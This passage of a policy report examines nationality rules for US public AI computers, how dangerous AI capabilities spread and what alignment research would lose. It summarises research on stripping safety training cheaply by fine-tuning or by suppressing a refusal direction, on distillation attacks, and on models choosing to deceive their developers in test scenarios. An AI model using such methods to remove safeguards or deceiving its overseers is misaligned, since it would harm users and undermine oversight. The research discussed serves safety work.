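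| American Science Cloud | If on an approved team | If on an approved team and vetted | If on an approved team and vetted | If on an approved team and vetted | If on an approved team and vetted |
| NAIRR under the Senate bill | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| National laboratories under the Cotton proposal | Yes | No | No | Not affected | No |

It is unclear whether the visitor may use NAIRR, because the January rules do not list barred institutions. If the American university gives the visitor an affiliation and an email address, he or she arguably works through a US organisation. The operator of a particular machine could still refuse access. Everyone on the team would pass the country test for Oak Ridge's small system, although other federal rules might exclude the visitor.

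Some of the differences have little to do with the danger that a researcher might misuse the machine. NAIRR excludes both the British academic and the professor at the unlisted Chinese university because they are foreign, but ACCESS can accept them. Since ACCESS also allocates some of the machines in NAIRR, the Chinese professor may be able to use a computer through ACCESS that is unavailable to them through NAIRR. The rules probably differ because Congress and NSF conceived NAIRR as a service for American researchers, whereas ACCESS follows the older custom of letting scientists bring their collaborators.

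The postdoc fares best under the existing rules, because every current American programme in the table will consider a Chinese citizen with a job at an American university. They fare worst under the Cotton proposal, which would ban them from the laboratory but admit a British citizen about whom the laboratory might know much less.

Funding restrictions could break up the team even when its members can share a computer. On an NSF-funded project, NSF's proposed ban would rule out the visitor, and the White House budget office's draft rule would probably rule out the professor at the unlisted university too. The British academic could apply to lead a related project on Britain's machines, but would have to check whether the other four could have accounts there.

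### What the operators can see

Operators know quite a lot about their account holders. New ACCESS users enter their citizenship and country of residence in their profiles. The network's rules do not bar anyone based on either answer, except perhaps through the terrorism list, but NSF could use the data to apply a nationality test quickly. The American Science Cloud prefers people to sign in with their own institution's login, so the employer in effect vouches for their identity.

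These checks are better at confirming a person's main job than at finding a hidden one. ACCESS relies on project leaders to vet their colleagues, and a professor can confirm a student's identity without knowing that the student has a contract in Wuhan. A researcher who conceals a second post, as Charles Lieber did at Harvard, would have a genuine university email address and American employer.

Most ACCESS services log or monitor what individuals do, according to ACCESS's *Privacy Policy*. Ordinary computing logs can show when somebody signed in, how many chip-hours a job used and how much data the user stored. Some federal systems allow closer inspection. Under MSD-LIVE's *Policies*, which cover a research platform on a government computer, officials may intercept, record, copy and inspect anything users do and any file they keep there. NAIRR has no uniform practice because each machine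 has its own privacy and security arrangements, according to the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Operators can learn little about a project's purpose even from complete logs. Training a small model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to comply can use the same code, chips and number of hours, and differ only in the training data. To tell the two jobs apart, someone would have to open the data files and understand them. Operators could do that after a tip-off or for a few very large allocations, but could hardly do it routinely for hundreds of projects.

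They also cannot track anything once a user has downloaded it. If the British academic writes an experiment and the American professor runs it on NAIRR, the machine's records will show only the professor's account. That may be legitimate, since the rules cover users, not co-authors. ACCESS forbids its project leaders to act as proxies for foreign researchers, but an operator would struggle to distinguish a proxy from a real collaborator without asking what each person contributed.

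## How dangerous AI capabilities spread, and how much passes through public research

The operator of a public computer usually knows where a user works but rarely what a computing job is for. How much this matters depends on the ways dangerous AI capabilities spread. In 1982 the Corson panel judged that little of the technology that reached the Soviet Union had passed through universities. AI capabilities can spread in more ways than microelectronics could, and some of those ways don't involve universities.

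### Open-weight models

Dangerous capabilities spread most widely when developers publish their models' weights. A company that does this can no longer monitor how people use the model or ban anyone from using it. Analysts measure this spread by the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a downloadable one that is about as good.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, according to the latest estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score on a general index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several major open releases since 2024 also trailed by two to six months at launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks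 AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can already use. Companies may have had equally strong models in private before releasing them, which would make the true delay longer.

Open models are further behind in hacking. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the better one performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry later estimated a gap of six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

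Open models struggle most with the hardest attacks. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 real flaws in a browser component. The best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could hijack the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gave it access.

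Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Stronger refusals would help only a little, because people who have a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing.

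Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies. Public research has contributed to some, such as GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI credits jointly to Z.ai and Tsinghua University. No American rule about shared computers would have affected that work.

### Copied answers, resold accounts and stolen weights

A closed model's capabilities can leak through distillation, the training of another model on its answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) this way since at least late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had earlier attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000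 fraudulent accounts, to three of these companies. Anthropic then told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

These numbers measure activity, but its effect is much less certain. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so copied answers are a small share of the total, though perhaps an unusually useful one. The agencies described copying as the core of the companies' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, had measured how much copying contributes to China's AI sector. The Decoder suggested that copying might explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. If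 so, copying spreads everyday abilities better than dangerous ones.

Some customers buy access to the original model instead of a copy. The three agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that get around the American companies' geographic limits. Other sales are legal. 台灣產經新聞網 cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had confirmed selling AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, and ACCESS, the university computing network, refuses an account to anyone "associated with" that list.

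The routes also combine. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of copying Claude, publishes the weights of its own models. An ability that Anthropic sells behind safeguards may therefore reach everyone a few months later without those safeguards.

Public evidence about the theft of model weights is scarce, partly because a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers through a research programme, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The models were weak by today's standards, but the leak shows the risk of giving copies to many approved users, because one careless user of any nationality is enough to cause a leak.

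### What attackers use

The best recent evidence on actual misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. Security testers had built such hacking tools to probe networks for defensive purposes.

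The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind these attacks, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker had lacked before.

By AISI's figures, one long run against the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Someone who can attack a network at these prices has little reason to write a three-page proposal to NAIRR and wait up to three months for a decision.

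Martin's account mentions neither stolen weights nor university computers. It is limited evidence, because the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. These tools are easy to detect, and a careful intelligence service would leave fewer traces. The account also covers only hacking, and a group trying to make a biological weapon might need different help.

### People and papers

Bucy's task force argued in 1976 that know-how spreads mainly through people who teach it. For AI, the most useful figures come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), in which Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. American universities therefore helped train some of the people behind a leading Chinese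 model, but DeepSeek could draw most of its team from elsewhere. The career data don't show what anyone learned in America, or whether access to a large computer contributed much to it.

Nobody has a comparable figure for published methods, because readers leave no record of how they used a paper. Public research probably matters more on this route than on any other, because universities publish most of what they find, while leading AI companies keep much of their best work to themselves. A nationality rule for computer accounts would leave the papers open to everyone, so it would slow this route only by preventing some of the research.

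### The arithmetic of a shared computer

Computing time is the one thing such a rule controls directly. An H100 chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second while training a model. Ten thousand hours on one chip therefore give

10,000 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.4×10^22 operations.

The 2025 control on model weights, since abandoned, applied above 10^26 operations, about 7,000 times that amount. David Baker's group received 5,000 hours of computing through NAIRR, which is at most half the smaller amount, assuming its chips were no faster than an H100.

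The 10^26 threshold makes public computers look safer than they are, because the leading open-weight models have needed far fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used about 4.2×10^24. The table uses both figures, along with the 50,000 hours in NAIRR's sample application and the roughly 1,360 H100-class chips in the five university systems that NAIRR draws on.

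| Computing time | Operations | Compared with 10^26 | Compared with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chip-hours (Baker's group) | 7.2×10^21 | 14,000 times less | 580 times less |
| 10,000 chip-hours | 1.4×10^22 | 7,000 times less | 290 times less |
| 50,000 chip-hours (sample application) | 7.2×10^22 | 1,400 times less | 58 times less |
| All 1,360 chips for a year | 1.7×10^25 | 6 times less | 4 times more |

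An ordinary project falls far short on either measure. The five systems together could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in about three months, but only if every other user stopped work, and the operators would notice that.

A government can also do this openly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token puts its training at about 6×10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek-V3.2 required. Yet Apertus has never been among the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek evidently had better methods or data, and a limit on computing would not address that advantage.

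### When a small allocation is enough

These calculations assume that someone trains a model from scratch, but a person with bad intentions can instead download a good open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, reports removing the safety training from a Meta model for less than $200 with a single chip.

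Copying a model's abilities can take just as little computing. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) improved an open model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, so a 10,000-hour allocation would cover more than 1,400 such runs. Finished models are also getting cheaper to use. AISI paid an average of $12.50 to run Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both it and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, solved every time. At V4-Pro's advertised price, AISI would have paid about $0.28.

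This is a good argument against treating a small allocation as harmless, but a much weaker one for checking users' nationality, because anyone can run the smallest jobs elsewhere. A foreigner whom NAIRR turned away could rent seven chip-hours commercially the same day for about $21, assuming a price of $3 an hour. The largest jobs are too big for public computers.

Specialised biological models are a harder case. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. About 70,000 H100-hours would reach the lower threshold, and NAIRR's sample application asks for 50,000. A biology group with a generous allocation could therefore train a model above that threshold. The threshold was precautionary, and many such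 models help to design medicines. But here a public computer could supply what a dangerous project needs, and NAIRR's published review criteria do not include the risk of misuse. Reviewers would learn more about the danger from a group's training plans than from its members' countries of birth.

### Safety research that also helps attackers

Some safety research has spread capabilities as a by-product. One example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it for language models partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those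 of a model with 175 billion weights that wasn't. The method made chatbots much easier to sell, which brought more money and competition into AI.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training with human feedback, argued in 2023 that simpler methods worked nearly as well at the time and that companies would increasingly have adopted human feedback anyway. That is plausible, given how much money a useful chatbot can make, though he may not be neutral about a method he helped invent. The work took place mostly inside AI companies, where rules for public computers would not have applied.

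Interpretability research has helped misuse more directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended on one simple internal pattern, and that a model stopped refusing when they suppressed it. Developers learned how fragile their safeguards were, but people who wanted unrestricted models also learned another way to get them. This probably helped them only a little, since fine-tuning could already remove the safeguards for under $200.

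Tests for dangerous capabilities need more care. A developer can train a model on the problems in a published hacking test until it passes. The 41 browser flaws that Kimi K3 failed to exploit come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University. Thorough testers also try to get the best possible performance out of a model. AISI did not do this for the open-weight models, and acknowledged that its scores are probably slightly too low as a result. If AISI had done so and published its methods, attackers could have used them. Evaluators can limit both problems by publishing scores without the questions or the methods used to improve performance. AISI and CAISI used both public and private tests.

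### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers if they notice the paper, can use it, and would not otherwise have had the knowledge. It helps defenders if somebody can turn the knowledge into a protection and the people at risk adopt it. The balance can therefore differ between fields.

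It is usually better to disclose a software flaw, because the company responsible can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security too readily. Some misuse of AI exploits weaknesses that nobody can patch, such as people's tendency to believe a convincing fake.

Events in 2026 support part of the case for openness. Defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws at record speed, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November.

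In another encouraging example, Anthropic's researchers in July published two cryptographic attacks that they had found with an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted, thought AI could hardly have gained this ability at a better time, because the world is replacing its encryption. Candidates that turn out to be weak can be dropped before anyone depends on them.

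The NCSC's evidence is less encouraging. Attackers succeeded by using familiar weaknesses that organisations had not repaired, so known fixes had not protected the people who needed them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also believes attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, at least for now. Both points fit Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on whether defenders can adopt a protection.

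Published weights do worse on this test than published papers, because a developer cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded, and anyone who buys a few chip-hours can remove the safeguards. But some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without weights. AISI treats the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. How much that time helps depends on whether defenders have access to the strongest closed models, which the June 2026 order took away from both foreigners and Americans.

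### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

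The companies mentioned no classification order. NSDD-189 would not have required one, because it does not cover a company's proprietary results. The closest precedent is the voluntary review scheme of the early 1980s, when the NSA feared it would miss a "blockbuster" paper. This time the discoverers took such a result to the government themselves. They also worked for private companies, so restrictions on publicly funded computers would not have affected the discovery.

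Withholding the method was sensible by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, because publishing it would probably help attackers sooner than defenders until most users have switched to post-quantum encryption. The newer post-quantum standards offer protection because they rest on different mathematics, but replacing encryption everywhere takes years. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved that date up to the first half of 2027.

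Secrecy may not last that long. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently within a few months. The companies themselves noted that other countries also have research laboratories, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Every capable rival also learned from the announcement that there was something to find, as rivals did from the first atomic explosion in the Corson panel's example.

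Meanwhile, outside cryptographers cannot check the findings or advise anyone on which systems to replace first. In their joint statement, the companies set no date for releasing the details and described no procedure for a university cryptographer, or a foreign government whose banks use the same algorithms, to request them. Officials' statements did not settle how serious the threat was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA, in its own statement, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

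## What international alignment research would lose

If dangerous capabilities spread mostly through downloads, resold accounts and companies, a nationality rule for public computers would prevent little harm. The rule might still be worth having if it barely hindered alignment research. How much it would hinder that research depends on how much of the work crosses borders and how much of it needs a large shared machine.

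### Who works with whom

Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign authors. When they do, the co-authors are most often in China. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook Britain as a source of co-authors in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data.

Newer counts cover AI as a whole or a neighbouring field. According to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Wired found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference, one of the largest in AI, were collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories. The share fell to 2.7%, from 3.0% the year before, when there were 134 such papers out of 4,497. In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with American authors, of which 29 also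 had British authors and 13 had Chinese authors.

A small share of papers can still be a large number. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by what they call "strategic bifurcation".

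Joint papers may also be better than average. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the claim in its title on a study of over 350,000 AI scientists. But strong researchers probably find foreign partners more easily, so the collaboration itself may not explain the papers' quality.

All these counts classify authors by where they work, so they understate how many researchers a nationality rule could affect. A Chinese citizen at Berkeley who writes a paper with an American colleague is not counted as an international collaborator, yet such a rule could remove that person from the project. No public count of alignment researchers by nationality seems to exist, so the share of the American field that the rule would affect is unknown.

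### What the existing arrangements share

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, is the most practical of the current arrangements. Its first round drew applications from 466 institutions, and the AI Security Institute asked 101 of them for full proposals. The Canadian and Australian governments support it through their AI safety institutes, as do American companies. Besides money, grantees can get advice from the British institute's researchers, credits for commercial AI models, and cloud computing. Amazon contributed £5m in cloud credits at the launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

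In 2024, several governments' AI testing institutes formed an international network. In a pilot exercise, they tested models with two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The British and American institutes have also tested unreleased models together, including OpenAI's o1. China was not a founding member, and in February 2025 it launched its own association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's "self-described counterpart" to the other countries' institutes.

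Chinese and American researchers meet in Singapore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a two-day meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei, Alibaba, Shanghai AI Lab and the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. It lists research that its contributors consider urgent, such as safeguards for open-weight models that survive retraining. It argues that safety research is often an "area of mutual interest", at least where it does not touch on sensitive intellectual property. Agreeing on a list of priorities does not require anyone to share models or access to computers.

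Scientists share even less in unofficial talks. At a meeting alongside the 2025 World AI Conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and safe-by-design research, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, suggested that countries explore recognising each other's test results, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported. That would require real exchange, because each side would need to know how the other had run its tests.

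| Arrangement | Chinese participants | What participants share | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | No Chinese funder | Money, advice, paid access to models | Yes, mostly commercial cloud credits |
| Network of government institutes | Not among the founders | Testing software and joint tests | None known |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes | Research priorities and safety practices | No |
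| Unofficial talks | Yes | Ideas and joint statements | No |

The arrangements that include China would survive a nationality rule for public computers because none of them depends on those computers. The political climate is a bigger threat to them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the United Nations in September 2025.

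### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the Californian foundation that runs NeurIPS announced it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The policy linked to a Treasury Department page covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the policy effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

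Senior Chinese researchers resigned, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology announced a boycott and accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchanges, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

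NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and replaced the link with one to the narrower list it was obliged to follow. But in April the association still refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assessed scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese university told the magazine that deciding whether to submit was difficult, partly because co-authors elsewhere had other priorities.

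The organisers imposed the wider ban without any government order, by mistakenly applying sanctions too broadly, and the retaliation continued after they corrected the mistake. A deliberate nationality rule for public computers could provoke a similar reaction, though it would attract less notice than a ban at a famous conference. Some contact continued despite the dispute, and Huawei and Alibaba staff contributed to the Singapore document a few weeks later.

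### Which research rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which safety research with a rival could go wrong. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than its partner. It might reveal unrelated secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or the rival might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

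They then apply these tests to four areas of work. Verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system or a data centre, does relatively well because it usually confirms what the owner has already said without creating new abilities. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also do relatively well because the participants write down what they all know. Shared infrastructure is harder because a computer that runs safety experiments can also run harmful ones. Evaluations are also harder because they may require secret knowledge of weapons and may reveal ways to get more out of a model.

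These are judgements about relative risk, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in the last two areas. They also do not assess how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. A protocol that only records what everyone already knows, for example, is safe partly because it transfers little new knowledge.

American and Chinese engineers might want to build a device that proves how much computing power a training run used. This verification project should be one of the easier ones, because the device would not make any model more capable. But the engineers might need detailed knowledge of the chips, and sharing unpublished designs could require an export licence. Inspectors at a data centre might learn how its owner protects it. Each side would also worry that the other had built in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and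 paying outsiders to find flaws, which works better for software than for hardware.

Suppose a Chinese university had joined *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training data affects a model's behaviour. The study compared versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. The ordinary version chose the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers, in 45% of test scenarios. The rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. Documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%.

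If this project ran on a public machine, it would count as shared infrastructure, one of the riskier areas. Yet it passes the four tests more easily than the chip device does. The models are far behind the best, and the method slightly lowered their scores on ordinary tasks. The researchers published the models and data anyway, and the work involved no state secrets. Somebody could use the method to make a model behave worse, but this effect was small and simpler methods exist. The main remaining danger is that a partner might divert computing time to another purpose.

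The four tests are therefore more useful than the ranking of areas. They work best when applied to one project at a time, whereas a nationality rule would exclude the Chinese partner from both projects without any review of either.

### How much computing the research needs

A lot of alignment research can be done on a few chips. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of how reasoning models can learn to refuse harmful requests, used two H100s. *SAFER* (2025), which studied the internal workings of the models that score answers during training, used RTX 4090Ds, gaming cards that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market.

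An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows that small experiments can advance alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and used the scores to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a test the agents had not seen. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not test and revise their proposals.

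The agents tried 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each comes to about 800 chip-hours of training. A university group could rent that for a few thousand dollars. It would also need access to the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at about $4 an hour each. An order like the one of June 2026 could be a bigger obstacle for a foreign team trying to repeat the study than exclusion from a public computer.

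Some questions need far more. Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. For each, twelve agents had eight H100s apiece for a week, or

12 × 8 × 7 × 24 = 16,128 chip-hours.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues needed even more computing time because they had to train models from scratch. Three of the four main versions each required a full training run of about 20,000 H100-hours.

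| Study | What the computing was for | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) | A whole study of alignment training | 153 (A100) |
| *SAFER* | Examining and training scoring models | About 435 (RTX 4090D) |
| Chen and colleagues, small models | 1,601 half-hour training runs | About 800 (H200) |
| Chen and colleagues, larger models | One week with twelve agents | About 16,000 per model (H100) |
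| Tice and colleagues | Three full training runs | About 60,000 (H100) |

Tice and colleagues wrote that their work was "only made possible" by two donors and by the Bristol centre that runs Isambard, Britain's public AI machine. The work used little of the machine's capacity. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives its size as 5,448 chips, enough to supply 60,000 chip-hours in about eleven hours. Renting the same amount at $3 per chip-hour would cost $180,000, which a large Alignment Project grant would cover but a small one would not.

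Most alignment researchers could do without shared public compute, but those who study how training shapes a model from the start often could not. More researchers may come to need it, because Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI agent works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much longer. Chen and colleagues' own agents succeeded on problems that people already knew how to measure, and the results may not carry over to problems that are hard to judge.

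### Whether there is much to lose

Sceptics can point out that American and Chinese safety researchers have few joint projects, and almost none of these can depend on NAIRR, which already excludes people who work in China. China also has its own safety researchers, who by early 2024 were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, many of them from 11 groups, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

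Chinese laboratories also have computing hardware. In July 2026 Huawei presented a system with 8,192 chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips that they access through partners abroad, but a safety study of 800 or even 60,000 chip-hours needs far less computing.

Published papers and models would stay available, and each side already uses the other's. Chen and colleagues ran both their larger experiments on Chinese open-weight models. The two public datasets they cite as examples of the agents' training material, BeaverTails and UltraChat, came from Peking University and Tsinghua. Wired found that 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2025 used Meta's Llama models.

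The sceptics are mostly right about direct work between the two countries. Their point about published results needs qualifying, though, because researchers who never meet may overlook each other's useful work even when it is free to download. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* found that American and Chinese researchers have long been moving apart in both whom they cite and whom they write with.

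The larger losses would fall on people the sceptics' argument leaves out. A foreign doctoral student at an American university might lose access to the computer the rest of the group uses. The student could still read the group's papers but not run experiments for the next one. Groups would have reason not to recruit such students, and some foreign researchers would probably leave, as many considered doing after the China Initiative.

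Allied researchers would suffer if other governments adopted similar rules. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing dangerous material from training data makes open models safer, was a collaboration between the American nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. An American cloud company donated chips, and the team used Isambard for tests in which it tried to undo the safeguards. Tice and colleagues used a model from that study as their baseline, which saved them one full training run. If Britain and the United States each admitted only their own citizens, joint teams could still divide the work, but any member without the required citizenship would depend on someone else to run the code.

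Commercial computing could replace some of what these researchers lost, for teams with a generous funder. At $3 an hour, Amazon's £5m in credits would buy about two million chip-hours, enough for 100 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. But the credits come from an American company, and the Remote Access Security Act could put foreigners' use of them at risk if it passes.

Replication would become harder for large training studies, where it is already weakest. A careful experimenter repeats a training run several times with different random starting points to see how much of the result is chance. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. They released their models, so others can test those, but checking whether a fresh run gives the same result would take another 20,000 chip-hours. The most convincing check would come from a group with no ties to the first, and a nationality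 rule reduces the number of groups that could attempt it. The rule hardly matters for small studies, because almost any laboratory can repeat them.

Published results are least likely to be enough for verification. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Soviet engineers could build their own without having to trust American ones. A device that measures another country's AI training is different, because each government would rely on it to catch the other cheating. Engineers from both sides would want to test it together, as American and Soviet scientists later did with methods for measuring nuclear explosions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could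 host trials. Early trials could also run on ordinary chips at a university, with no secrets on the machine, but only if engineers from both countries could have accounts there.

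## Access rules between open and closed, compared

A government that wanted to guard its AI computers more deliberately than NAIRR and ACCESS do could choose from at least five designs. The table assumes that reviewers would still judge a project's merit under each, as they do now.

| Design | How it works | Who runs it | Main extra cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to any approved project | Everyone on an approved project gets an account | The programme's reviewers | Foreign teams use scarce chip time | Describe a harmful project as a harmless one |
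| Closed to listed institutions | Staff check each user's employer against government lists | Operators and universities | Checking, and partnerships dropped out of caution | Hide a second post |
| Closed to some nationalities | Staff check citizenship | Operators | Lost foreign students and colleagues | Ask an eligible colleague to run the job |
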